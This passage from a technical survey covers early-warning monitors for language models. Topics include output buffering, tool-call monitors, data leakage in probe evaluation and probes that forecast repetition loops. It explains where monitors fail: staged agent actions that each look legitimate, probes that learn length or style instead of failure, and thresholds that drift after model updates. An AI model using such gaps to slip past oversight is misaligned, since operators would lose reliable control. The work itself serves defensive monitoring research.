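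Checks by a second model or a human reviewer are so slow that many responses would finish first. Pausing the model during the check reduces the minimum lead to one token but makes the user wait. If the monitor raises false alarms on 5% of healthy responses and a second model takes 2 seconds to check each one, the average healthy response takes only 0.1 seconds longer. If a human takes a minute instead, the average delay is 3 seconds, but each user whose response is wrongly flagged waits the full minute. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that supports checks by a second model. It scores all the text and sends only flagged content to a slower model that reasons about it.

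The monitor's settings can add to these figures. *PGuard* can save computation by reporting a score only once every p tokens. With p = 10, the monitor can take up to nine more tokens, or 0.18 seconds, to detect a warning sign that appears just after a score. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* flags a response only after two unsafe tokens in a row, which guards against stray high scores but delays the flag by one token.

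### Holding back text and actions

An operator can also do without a forecast by having the software always hide the latest k tokens from the reader. If a detector raises its alarm d tokens after the onset, the reader sees none of the failure as long as d is less than k. Monitor C from the first section raised its alarm on the bridge answer at token 18, eight tokens after the onset. With nine tokens held back, the reader has seen only "Its designer was", and the software can delete the rest and try again.

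At 50 tokens a second, a nine-token buffer delays the first word by 0.18 seconds. After that the text arrives at its usual speed.

The buffer size needed depends on the detector's delay. Itkin's best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on average to flag the fabrication onsets they caught, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens. Those are averages, so a 13-token buffer would be too short for the slower detections. A more serious problem is that every detector caught less than a third of the onsets, and a buffer doesn't help if the failure never triggers an alarm. With the misses included, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

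Detectors of harmful text react faster. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that in nearly 86% of responses, the first flagged token fell within the sentence annotators had marked. When responses included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the classifier found the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Holding back 128 tokens would delay the text by about 2.6 seconds. But if the operator never shows the reasoning to users, a detection anywhere in it comes before they have read any of the answer.

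The same idea works for agents, because software can hold a tool call until a monitor has checked it. The monitor built by Gu and colleagues reads the task, the access rules, the earlier steps and the proposed action, then allows the action, asks for clarification or blocks it. This check needs no lead time, because the harmful action has not happened yet. But the monitor must distinguish risky actions from permitted ones. If the agent is authorised to send a report containing personal data, blocking it as soon as it opens the data would be a mistake. Gu and colleagues therefore trained their monitor to let the agent continue until there is a visible sign of risk, to prefer asking for clarification while that can still help, and to block the action at the last step where blocking prevents the harm.

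Operators still need a true forecast when they can't delay the output. A buffer of two or three seconds would be hard to tolerate in a live spoken conversation. Holding back text also doesn't prevent harm that occurs while the model is writing, such as computing time wasted in a repetition loop.

Checking each action separately may also fail because the harm may lie in the sequence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) describes an agent handling university admissions that publishes criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses how well applicants fit the faculty. Each step looks legitimate, but together they prepare for the selection of favoured candidates. The benchmark puts the onset at the first openly unethical action and tests whether monitors can predict it from the earlier steps. A monitor that judges each action in isolation would let all the preparation through, and by the time it blocked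 the last step, the skewed criteria would already be in force.

Forecasts also help when the intervention is slow and pausing the agent would be disruptive. If an agent takes 20 seconds per step, a warning three steps ahead gives a human reviewer a minute to read the record while the agent keeps working.

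## Keeping training and test data apart

After fixing the onset rule and the two intervals, a developer still has to divide the labelled examples between training and testing. The test score should show how well the monitor will perform on responses it has never seen. Leakage, meaning information in the training data or the inputs that would not be available in deployment, usually makes this score too high. Studies of brain recordings show that the effect can be large.

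### What went wrong with brain recordings

EEG researchers who train classifiers to detect a disease need many examples, so they cut each recording into windows of a few seconds. Many then assign the windows to the training and test sets at random, which puts windows from the same person in both. Windows from one person look more alike than windows from different people, so a classifier can score well by recognising the person, or even the part of the recording, without learning anything about the disease.

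*Machine learning seizure prediction* (2023) examines a common version of this practice. Researchers label one stretch of a recording as pre-seizure and another as ordinary, cut both into small windows, and set aside randomly chosen windows for testing. In the study, a neural network learned to predict "fake seizures" marked in real EEG at places that had nothing to do with the patient's biology. The network needed only some difference between the two stretches, and any two stretches of EEG differ in some way.

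In *Methodological Issues in Evaluating Machine Learning Models for EEG Seizure Prediction*, Shafiezadeh, Duma and colleagues (2023) measured how the way data is split affects the accuracy of a standard classifier, XGBoost. They used recordings of eight patients from a public database and ten of their own. With random splits, accuracy was 79% on the public data and 82% on their own. When they tested the classifier on a patient it had not been trained on, accuracy fell to 50% and 51%. In that test on the public data, it flagged an average of 56% of the pre-seizure samples and 56% of the ordinary ones.

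In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) reproduced two published neural networks without changing them. The first had to tell 49 people with Alzheimer's disease from 49 people who had memory complaints but no dementia. Its accuracy was 99.8% when windows from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, and 53.0% when they could not, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The second network identified windows that contained a seizure, in 14 patients, and its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1% under the same change. The smaller drop makes sense because each patient had windows of both kinds, so the network could not simply give each person one label. They also checked 63 published studies that used deep learning to identify disorders from EEG, and found that only 17 clearly kept each person's data in one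 set.

*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, September 2026) compares results from the same classifier and input features, changing only how the data are split into training and test sets. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Recordings | Random windows | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| 121 children, with or without ADHD | 95.6% | 61.0% |
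| 149 adults, with or without Parkinson's disease | 92.0% | 56.2% |

The children's recordings yielded 15,014 windows, but Aggul treats the sample size as 121. For the best model tested on held-out children, the 95% confidence interval for balanced accuracy was 66% to 80%, which is wide for a dataset with so many windows.

These drops may be partly due to differences between patients rather than leakage. If each patient's seizures have their own warning signs, a predictor could work well for the patient it was trained on and fail for everyone else. A fair test of a device fitted to one patient would train the predictor on that patient's earlier seizures and have it predict later ones.

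Alasade and colleagues accept either design in their 2026 review, as long as researchers split the data by patient or by time. Of the 17 seizure prediction studies they reviewed, they rated eight at high risk of bias and nine as unclear. They also ask researchers to keep overlapping windows from being split between the training and test sets, and to decide in advance how to smooth scores and how long to pause after an alarm. They say reports should use standard definitions of the minimum lead and the occurrence period, and always state false alarms per hour and the share of time a patient spends under warning.

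### Neighbouring tokens from one response

For a probe, tokens correspond to EEG windows. Suppose a developer splits the tokens of the bridge answer at random, putting "Harold" in the training set and "Finch" in the test set. Both tokens are labelled "fabricated", and the model computed their activations from almost the same text. A probe can therefore classify "Finch" correctly by identifying the response, even if it can't detect invented names.

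Itkin gives the numbers needed to work out how much this could inflate a score. In RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people have marked the fabrications, about 4% of tokens are fabricated. A token is fabricated with probability 0.907 if the token before it was, and 0.0044 if it was not.

Now take a rule that knows nothing about fabrication. The developer puts a random 80% of tokens in the training set. For each test token, the rule finds the nearest earlier training token in the same response and copies its label. That token is one place back in 80% of cases, two places back in 16% and three places back in about 3%. If each label depends only on the one before it, the chance that a fabricated token's neighbour is also fabricated is 0.907 at one place, 0.82 at two and 0.75 at three. The rule therefore catches this share of the fabricated tokens:

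0.8 × 0.907 + 0.16 × 0.82 + 0.032 × 0.75 + … ≈ 0.89

It flags only about 0.5% of clean tokens. The AUROC of a two-valued score is the average of its sensitivity and the share of clean tokens it leaves unflagged, which here is (0.89 + 0.995) / 2 ≈ 0.94.

The rule is useless as a monitor. The tokens just before an onset are nearly always clean, so the rule copies "clean" and misses almost every onset. On a new response it has no labels to copy, so its AUROC is 0.5. A real probe recognises neighbouring tokens less reliably than this rule does, so the probe's score will usually be less inflated.

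The developer can detect the leak by splitting the data again by whole responses and seeing how far the score falls. Another sign is that the monitor does well inside fabricated passages but poorly at their first tokens, although a monitor trained without the leak may show the same pattern. Putting all the tokens of a response in the same set prevents the leak. The developer should also calculate confidence intervals by resampling responses rather than tokens. RAGTruth's test set, for example, has about 341,000 tokens, but they come from only 2,700 responses.

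### Several responses to one prompt

Splitting by response is not enough if the developer has sampled several responses to each prompt. If the model invents a designer in all six answers about the bridge, and five of them are in the training set, a probe can predict the label of the sixth from the question alone. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that this kind of leak inflated the results of an earlier paper and of earlier versions of the current one, because a random split had divided rows from the same source item between the training and test sets. Kirin now splits by question and resamples questions to compute the confidence intervals.

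Paraphrases and shared names can leak in the same way. "Who designed the bridge?" and "Name the bridge's architect" are different prompts, but a probe trained on one has an advantage on the other. In its main test, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) keeps all six responses to a prompt in the same set. A stricter test links items that share an identifier and keeps each linked cluster in one set.

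Leakage can also push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset of paired examples that were nearly identical but had opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the training example most similar to a test example had the opposite label. Accuracy at one layer was 24% with the random split and 56% when pairs were kept together. The best layer reached about 88%, so a developer who chose layers by their random-split scores could have discarded good ones.

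Exact duplicates are easy to miss because they can arise after the model has processed the text. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), averaging the activations of short or formulaic responses sometimes produced identical vectors. Probes then scored close to 1.0 even in a control designed to have nothing to learn. Keeping duplicates on the same side of the train-test split removed the leak.

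A control with random labels can expose such problems if the developer gives all responses to the same prompt the same random label. *The Model's Tell* (2026) instead shuffled the labels among individual samples, retrained its probes and got scores near 0.5, as expected with random labels. But if six responses to one prompt each receive their own random label, recognising the prompt doesn't help a probe predict the labels, and the control misses the leak. If the six share a label, a probe that still beats chance on the test set must be recognising prompts, just as the network recognised stretches of EEG around the fake seizures.

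### Text from after the onset

An evaluation of an early-warning monitor must exclude tokens that come after the failure has begun. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) aligned 1,136 fabricated passages at their first token. The detector's average score rose from 0.45 just before the onset to 0.65 by about the twentieth token. If an evaluator pools all these tokens, the later ones raise the monitor's measured performance because they are easier to detect.

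Cutting the text before the onset fixes this, but a badly placed cut can leak too. Kirin first cut each response at the line where the model gives its final answer. In a logic task, 871 of 1,557 responses (56%) had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could check an answer instead of predicting one. For mathematics problems, Kirin cut at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. The correct number also determined the label, so the length of the text depended on the label. Kirin then used only the first 48 tokens of responses to logic questions, left out any responses that had already stated an answer, and got an AUROC of 0.758.

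Healthy responses have no point where failure begins, so the developer must choose where to cut them. If failing responses are cut at token 200 on average and healthy ones at token 50, the probe can learn to tell early tokens from late ones. Drawing the cuts for healthy responses from the same range of positions prevents this. If the score collapses when every cut is moved a few tokens earlier, the probe was probably relying on the failure itself.

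### Length, style and text from another model

In the dataset studied by *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), fabricated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0, so a probe that only estimates length would do well on it. *HalluCXR* (2026) found that length alone predicted fabrication in chest X-ray descriptions with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and the type of question raised the AUROC only to 0.858. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors.

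Length can be a real clue to failure, because a longer answer has more room for errors. But nobody knows the final length while the model is still writing, so a monitor that depends on it will fail in deployment. The problem is extreme for repetition loops, which run until they use up the token allowance. Developers can check for this dependence by training a classifier on length alone and comparing its scores with the monitor's. They can then match failing and healthy responses by length, or compare them only at the same token positions.

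Writing style can reveal the label when failures and healthy examples come from different datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. If all the harmful prompts come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, a probe can score almost perfectly by learning to tell the datasets apart. A quick way to check for this problem is to train a classifier that only counts words. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), one scored 0.993 on a refusal dataset, so a high probe score there would be weak evidence about the model's internal state. It helps to have both labels in every source, and to test on sources that were not used to train the probe.

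When a test set supplies ready-made answers, a detector can also score well from their wording alone. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six test sets for fabrication and found that four put both the correct and the fabricated answer into the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a score based only on the wording of the two answers reached 0.98. On the two sets where models wrote their own answers, the same kind of score was no better than chance.

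Text by another model also carries that model's style. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* compared how uncertain a language model was about each next token in fabricated and faithful text. The gap was 0.295 when different models had written the two texts, but only 0.090 when the same model had written both. Much of the larger gap was probably due to the difference between writers, not to fabrication. A deployed output monitor reads text written by the model it monitors, so the training responses should come from that model too, with labels added afterwards. If a probe scores lower on the model's own responses, it has probably learned to recognise the other writer.

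### Layer and threshold chosen on the test data

A developer who tries every layer and reports the best test score has used the test data to design the monitor. Suppose the test set has 20 failing and 20 healthy responses, and the probes at 32 layers all have no predictive power. Their AUROCs will scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the 32 scores were independent, the best would average about 0.69. Activations at neighbouring layers are similar, so the best score will be inflated by less than this, but it should still be compared with a benchmark above 0.5. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* therefore compares its best layer's score with the best score from the same search on scrambled labels.

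The threshold should also be chosen without using the test data. If the developer sets it so that exactly 5% of the healthy test responses trigger an alarm, the reported false-alarm rate will be 5% whatever the rate in deployment. *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting* recommends separate data sets for fitting the model, making design choices and computing the final score. It calls the second set "testing" and the third "validation", the reverse of the usual names in machine learning, so readers need to check which set a "validation score" comes from. The developer of a monitor can split the training data further to choose the layer, use the calibration set only to choose the threshold, and run the finished monitor on the test set once.

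### A model update after training

Even when training and test data are cleanly split, both usually come from the same version of the language model. Developers change the model after deployment, and a probe trained on the old version's activations may not work on the new version's.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43 to 54%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast, with losses of 8 to 10 points out of 100 after small fine-tuning runs on one model.

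A monitor can keep nearly the same AUROC after a model update and still fail at its old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but many more harmless prompts can exceed the old threshold.

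Developers can detect this by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts after every update and counting the alarms. In nine of Shire and Kim's comparisons, resetting the threshold on such prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to 0.96–1.02 times its target. Checking sensitivity also requires examples of failures, preferably generated by the updated model.

### A splitting procedure

The steps below prevent most of these leaks if the developer follows them in order and finishes the split before training any probe.

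1. **Group by prompt and scenario.** Put all tokens of a response, all responses to a prompt, and all paraphrases and paired versions of that prompt into one group. For an agent, include every run of the same task in the same simulated environment. Then divide whole groups among the training, calibration and test sets. Compute any scaling of the activations from the training groups alone, as *READER* (2026) does with 100 responses per prompt. Count failures by group as well, since 20 failures from four prompts may tell little more than four separate ones.

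2. **Hold out whole sources.** Reserve at least one dataset, prompt template or type of attack for testing only, and make sure it contains both failing and healthy cases. *The Model's Tell* reports separate scores for new content, new types of attack and both together. Separate scores show which kind of novelty the monitor can't handle, which a single average would hide.

3. **Split by time or model version if deployment requires it.** A monitor that will run on next month's traffic needs a test on conversations later than its training data. If it will stay in place through model updates, the developer should train it on one version and test it on the next, with the old threshold unchanged. A team that retrains its probe for every release can skip the version test but still has to repeat the other steps each time.

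4. **Audit for overlap.** Search for exact and near-duplicate prompts, responses and activation vectors across the sets. Train one classifier on length and another on word counts, and repeat the whole procedure with one random label per group. If the search finds overlap, remove the duplicates from the training set and retrain. Deleting them from the test set instead could make it less like the traffic the monitor will meet.

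## Training a probe to fire early: the case of repetition loops

Repetition loops waste computing time and often leave the user without an answer, but they are less serious than deception or harmful advice. They are a good test case for early warning because they have a fairly clear beginning and occur often enough to study. De Negri and colleagues used them to try out their PREWARN protocol.

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and small ones are especially prone to loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several reasoning models problems from a mathematics competition. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a model from the same family with 32 billion parameters looped in 37%. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops. Once a loop starts,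 it tends to continue because each repetition increases the probability the model assigns to the next one.

### The responses and their labels

De Negri and colleagues studied three open, non-reasoning models: Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They collected 3,630 prompts from seven sources, covering mathematics, code, instruction following and medical reasoning. Each model answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The researchers kept all ten responses to a prompt in the same data set and used two of the sources only for testing. In the main test set, 116 of the Apertus responses looped (3.2%), as did 284 from Llama (7.8%) and 315 from Mistral (8.6%).

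By their definition, a loop continues until the token limit, so only responses that reached the limit needed a label. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each of these with its prompt, judged whether it had degenerated into a loop, and if so, quoted the words where the loop began. Some repetition is useful, as when a model checks N = 41, then N = 42, then N = 43, repeating a template but doing new work each time. The judge's instructions therefore suggested checking whether the response would lose information the task needs if every occurrence except the first were deleted.

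Four reviewers then checked 1,024 test responses that had reached the limit, with one reviewer for each response. They confirmed 97 to 99% of the judge's loops. For the confirmed loops, they kept the judge's onset in 74% of cases for Apertus, 92% for Llama and 87% for Mistral. Most corrections were small, but 13 of the 139 Apertus onsets were off by at least 256 tokens, and in ten of those the judge had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. The results below use the reviewers' labels, while the training labels came from the judge alone.

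The onset is the first token of the first pass through the loop, before anything has repeated. If a model gets stuck on a 60-token passage, the repetition becomes visible only at the 61st token, when the second pass begins. Under this strict convention, an alarm at the 40th token counts as a detection, even though no repetition is visible yet.

### Labels that turn positive before the onset

To train a loop detector, a developer would label tokens as positive from the onset onwards. De Negri and colleagues wanted a forecast, so they made the labels turn positive 256 tokens earlier. With o as the onset, the label for token t is

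y = 1 if t ≥ o − 256, and y = 0 otherwise

A probe trained on labels that turn positive before a loop starts learns to give high scores to text in which no loop has started. In a comparison of 26 training strategies on Apertus, these earlier labels helped. When training tokens came from a 512-token window around the onset, probes trained on labels that turned positive at the onset gave early warnings for 54% of the loops they flagged. Making the labels turn positive 256 tokens earlier raised this to 66%. Labels that rose gradually towards the onset did no better.

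Most tokens in a looping response lie deep inside the loop, where it is easy to recognise. To avoid filling the training set with these easy cases, the researchers sampled from a 512-token window centred on the loop's onset. For healthy responses, they placed the window at random, and they used four healthy responses for every looping one. The window around the onset begins where the labels turn positive, 256 tokens before the loop, so every training token from a looping response is a positive example and all the negative examples come from healthy responses. Training therefore never contrasts the last 256 tokens before a loop with earlier tokens from the same response, and a probe can do well by recognising responses that will loop at some point.

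The researchers trained a probe at every layer except the lowest and used validation data to choose the one that flagged the most tokens in the 256 before a loop began. They set each probe's threshold so that at most 1% of healthy responses triggered an alarm. The chosen probe also had to flag at least 30% of the tokens inside the loops, so that it would detect the failure as well as predict it. They selected layer 15 for Apertus and Llama and layer 5 for Mistral, out of 32 layers numbered from 0.

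These probes are "frozen": they read the model's own activations, unchanged. De Negri and colleagues also trained "adapted" probes, which change the layers below the probe so that the warning signs become easier to read. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

In their probes, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, training adjusts only about 131,000 new ones. The design comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), where it improved the detection of fabricated names.

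Adapters inside the running model would change what it writes, so an operator has to process the text a second time through an adapted copy of the lower layers. For a probe at layer 15, the second pass runs 16 of the 32 layers, which adds roughly half the original model's computation. At layer 30, it nearly doubles the total.

### How PREWARN scores the alarms

The operator first chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, here 5% of healthy responses. PREWARN then finds the lowest threshold that stays within this limit on the validation data and uses that threshold unchanged on the test data.

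Suppose a loop begins at token 1,000 and runs to the 4,096-token limit, and a monitor flags token 700, tokens 900 to 925, and every token from 1,041 onwards.

| Measure | Definition | In this response |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning rate | Among looping responses with an alarm, the share whose first alarm comes before the onset | Counts as early |
| Lead | Median distance between the first alarm and the onset | 300 tokens before |
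| Warning coverage | Share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags | 26 of 256 (10%) |
| Pre-window coverage | Share of all earlier tokens that the monitor flags | 1 of 743 (0.1%) |
| Post-onset coverage | Share of tokens from the onset onwards that the monitor flags | 3,056 of 3,097 (99%) |

None of these measures is enough alone. A monitor that flags a third of all tokens at random has a warning coverage of about 33%, and only its equally high pre-window coverage shows that its flags don't predict when the loop will start. The early-warning rate leaves out loops that never trigger an alarm, so it has to be read alongside the share of loops detected.

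The early-warning rate also counts an alarm as a success however long before the loop it comes, because the occurrence period lasts for the rest of the response. This makes success easy, so De Negri and colleagues compare each monitor with random alarms at the same false-alarm budget. The early-warning rate of the random alarms depends only on where the loops begin.

### Results at a 5% false-alarm budget

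The adapted probes in this table read the same layer as the frozen ones, so the adapters are the only difference between them.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning rate, random alarms | 24.6% | 34.0% | 16.7% |
| Early-warning rate, frozen probe | 65.8% | 59.4% | 26.2% |
| Early-warning rate, adapted probe | 69.5% | 65.5% | 30.9% |
| Median first alarm, frozen probe | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
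| Median first alarm, adapted probe | 214 tokens before | 236 tokens before | 76 tokens after |
| Warning coverage, frozen probe | 18.6% | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| Pre-window coverage, frozen probe | 6.3% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Warning coverage, adapted probe | 52.3% | 48.8% | 14.7% |
| Pre-window coverage, adapted probe | 35.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |

On Apertus and Llama, the frozen probes raised an alarm before most loops began, and they flagged about three times as many tokens in the last 256 before onset as in the earlier text. On Mistral, most alarms came after the loop had started, and the probe did not flag more tokens as the loop approached.

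Random alarms look better in this table than they would in use, because they went off in only about a third of the looping responses, whereas the frozen probes caught at least 99%. Random alarms gave early warnings for about 8% of all loops on Apertus, 10% on Llama and 6% on Mistral. Even the Mistral probe, which worked mainly as a detector, did much better than chance, giving early warnings for 26% of all loops.

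Mistral's loops also start sooner. Half of them had begun by about token 410, compared with about 820 for Apertus and 1,140 for Llama. These figures are inferred from the median delay of an untrained rule in the study that raises its alarm only at token 4,096. A probe on Mistral therefore has less text in which to detect a warning sign. De Negri and colleagues suggest that the signal may be weak or absent until the loop begins.

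AUROC was almost useless for comparing the monitors. The frozen probes reached 0.999 on Apertus and Llama and 0.992 on Mistral. The rule that waits for token 4,096 uses only the length of the response, yet it reached 0.999 or higher on all three models. It scores this well because every loop runs to the limit and hardly any healthy response does, but it detects loops thousands of tokens too late. Even random scores reached 0.88 to 0.90, because a longer response has more chances to receive one very high score.

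The tiny differences in AUROC between probes were consistent from validation to test, but they were a poor guide to early warning. Among 27 probes on Apertus, the ranking by validation AUROC agreed only weakly with the ranking by warning coverage on the test set (a Kendall correlation of 0.33, where 1 means the same order). Ranking the probes by validation warning coverage instead raised the correlation to 0.94. AUROC also stayed above 0.96 at every layer of Apertus, even though warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

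The study also tested five untrained rules that measure either how much of the recent text repeats or how confident the model is about each token. The best had early-warning rates of 30% on Apertus, 36% on Llama and 20% on Mistral, only slightly above random alarms. Text repeats only after the first pass through a loop, and the model's confidence rises only when it starts copying that pass, so both signals normally appear after the onset. With a 10% budget, two of the repetition rules did better on Llama. They warned before 52 to 53% of the loops they flagged, compared with 37% for random alarms and 72% for the frozen probe. None of the alternatives was a trained classifier that reads the text, so the results don't show that early warning requires activations.

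The false-alarm budget makes a large difference to the frozen probes:

| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% early | 18% early | 8% early |
| 5% | 66% early | 59% early | 26% early |
| 10% | 75% early | 72% early | 38% early |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the median alarm came after the loop had started on all three models. An operator who can accept very few false alarms can therefore use the probe mainly to detect loops rather than to predict them.

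Even at 5%, false alarms outnumber early warnings on Apertus, where loops are rarest. In 1,000 responses, about 32 would loop. The frozen probe would warn before 21 of them but also raise around 54 false alarms on healthy responses.

Detecting a loop after it starts saves almost as much computing time as predicting it. The median Mistral loop lasts about 3,700 tokens, so stopping it 108 tokens after it starts still avoids 97% of the waste. The main practical reason to act earlier would be that a model recovers more easily before the loop has taken hold.

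### What adapters and longer runs of flags add

The adapters more than doubled warning coverage on every model but raised the early-warning rate by only about 4 to 6 percentage points. Much of the extra coverage comes from responses that already had an early alarm. That extra coverage doesn't help an operator who stops the model at the first alarm, so 50% more computation is hard to justify.

Many of the additional flags also came long before the onset. On Apertus, the adapters raised pre-window coverage from 6% to 35%. The probe may detect early that a response will loop, which would fit its training, or it may raise its scores whenever a response runs long.

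The probes could be responding to length, because loops on Apertus and Llama usually begin after a typical healthy response has ended. Every probe also flagged more tokens in healthy responses the longer they ran. De Negri and colleagues found that, on Apertus, the adapted probes flagged a larger share of tokens more than 1,000 tokens before a loop than at any of the first 2,048 positions in healthy responses. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain those flags. On Llama, the probes flagged long healthy responses at the same rate as looping ones, so they may partly be detecting length.

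A simple extra baseline would help settle this. The study's only length rule raises an alarm at the token limit. Another rule could raise one earlier, for example at token 1,500 if no more than 5% of healthy responses run that long. It would warn before every loop that starts after that point, without using any activations. Comparing its early-warning rate with the probe's would show how much the probe adds.

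De Negri and colleagues also tried requiring 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row before an alarm, resetting the threshold each time to keep the 5% budget. Isolated flags no longer caused false alarms, so the threshold could be lower and more tokens exceeded it. For the frozen Mistral probe, warning coverage rose from 3% with single flags to 41% with runs of 64. But the median alarm moved from 108 to 114 tokens after the onset because the monitor had to wait for a run to finish, so warning coverage alone would make the change look better than it was.

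### Prompts from new sources

On the two held-out sources, competitive programming and medical reasoning, the frozen probes still detected nearly all the loops with the same thresholds, but their early-warning rate fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Random alarms scored 14% and 20% respectively, so the Mistral probe's alarms were timed worse than chance. On Apertus, the probe's early-warning rate fell to 46%, based on only 24 loops.

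Part of this drop may come from the threshold. On the new sources, the frozen probes raised false alarms on about 0.3% of healthy responses, far below the 5% budget. Resetting the threshold using healthy responses from those sources could lower it and would probably produce earlier alarms. An operator would need to collect such responses before relying on the monitor for a new kind of task.

The adapted probes held up better on average, but their results varied widely. On Apertus, they warned before almost all of the 24 loops, 23 of which came from competitive programming. On Llama, the adapted probe at layer 6, where adapted probes did best in validation, had an early-warning rate of 53% overall, with 95% on competitive programming and 2% on medical reasoning. On Mistral, the adapted probe at layer 11 averaged 73% across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.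 Anyone deploying such a probe would have to test the particular copy they intend to use.

How often the frozen Llama probe fired early also varied among the familiar sources. It fired before the loop began for about two-thirds of the loops it flagged on the two largest sets of mathematics problems, but for only 26% of those it flagged on instruction-following prompts.

### Loops in reasoning models

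Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, report much longer warning times for reasoning models. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. Their forecasts cover loops of repeated statements. They found that these loops often follow a burst of hesitation, in which many sentences begin with "But" or "Wait".

They averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence and applied a linear classifier trained to separate looping text from normal text. They then accumulated its scores with a method called CUSUM:

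Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here xᵢ is the score for sentence i, and r is the average score in normal reasoning. S grows over a series of high scores, but soon falls back after a single high score if the following ones are low. The monitor raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold for three to five sentences, depending on the model.

Across eight models, this gave early warnings for 64 to 76% of loops, on average about 1,300 to 1,870 tokens ahead. De Negri and colleagues' probes had similar sensitivity on Apertus and Llama, but the false-alarm rate here was 24 to 34%, about five to seven times their false-alarm budget. Duan and colleagues also had easier conditions in some ways, since they used greedy decoding, tested on equal numbers of looping and normal responses, and tuned the settings separately for each model.

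The lead times aren't directly comparable either, because the two studies place the onset differently. Duan and colleagues place it where sentences begin to repeat, but they found that a model often repeats the same ideas in different words before that. A judge looking for the first occurrence of the pattern might place the onset in this earlier stage, in which case some of Duan and colleagues' early warnings would count as detections of a loop that had already begun.

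Their work provides some evidence that acting early helps. When the monitor detected a loop, the researchers inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. In one 7-billion-parameter model, 80% of responses finished their reasoning when the researchers intervened after the repetition had started, compared with 88% when they used the early alarm.

Detecting a loop after it has started can still shorten responses considerably. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to recognise such loops, cut the text there and let the model continue from a short prompt. On a set of difficult science questions at temperature 0, this shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's responses by 54%, while accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%.

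Attention patterns, which describe how much weight a model gives to each earlier token, may also help predict repetition loops. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) that, in loops provoked by adversarial prompts, these patterns drift from normal before the repetition starts.

Forecasts from the first few hundred tokens are much weaker. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection ...*, tried to predict whether a model would fail to finish its reasoning within 10,000 tokens. The model failed to finish on 38% of the 200 competition problems they used. After 50 tokens, a probe had an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a classifier that used the model's uncertainty and the amount of repetition so far. Averaged over nine positions, the probe's advantage was 0.035, too small to confirm with 200 problems.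 Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus that value, so even a probe with no predictive power would tend to score slightly better than chance.

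## Counting false alarms per token, per response and per hour

De Negri and colleagues allowed false alarms on 5% of healthy responses, while Itkin allowed them on 1% of faithful tokens. A typical response in Itkin's data has about 120 tokens, so if each token carried an independent 1% risk, about 70% of clean responses would trigger an alarm. A false-alarm rate can't be interpreted without its unit, and converting between units depends on how many chances the monitor has to raise a false alarm.

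### The seizure formula and time in warning

Seizure researchers count false alarms per hour. Batista, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction*, use the standard formula:

false alarms per hour = F / (T − F × R)

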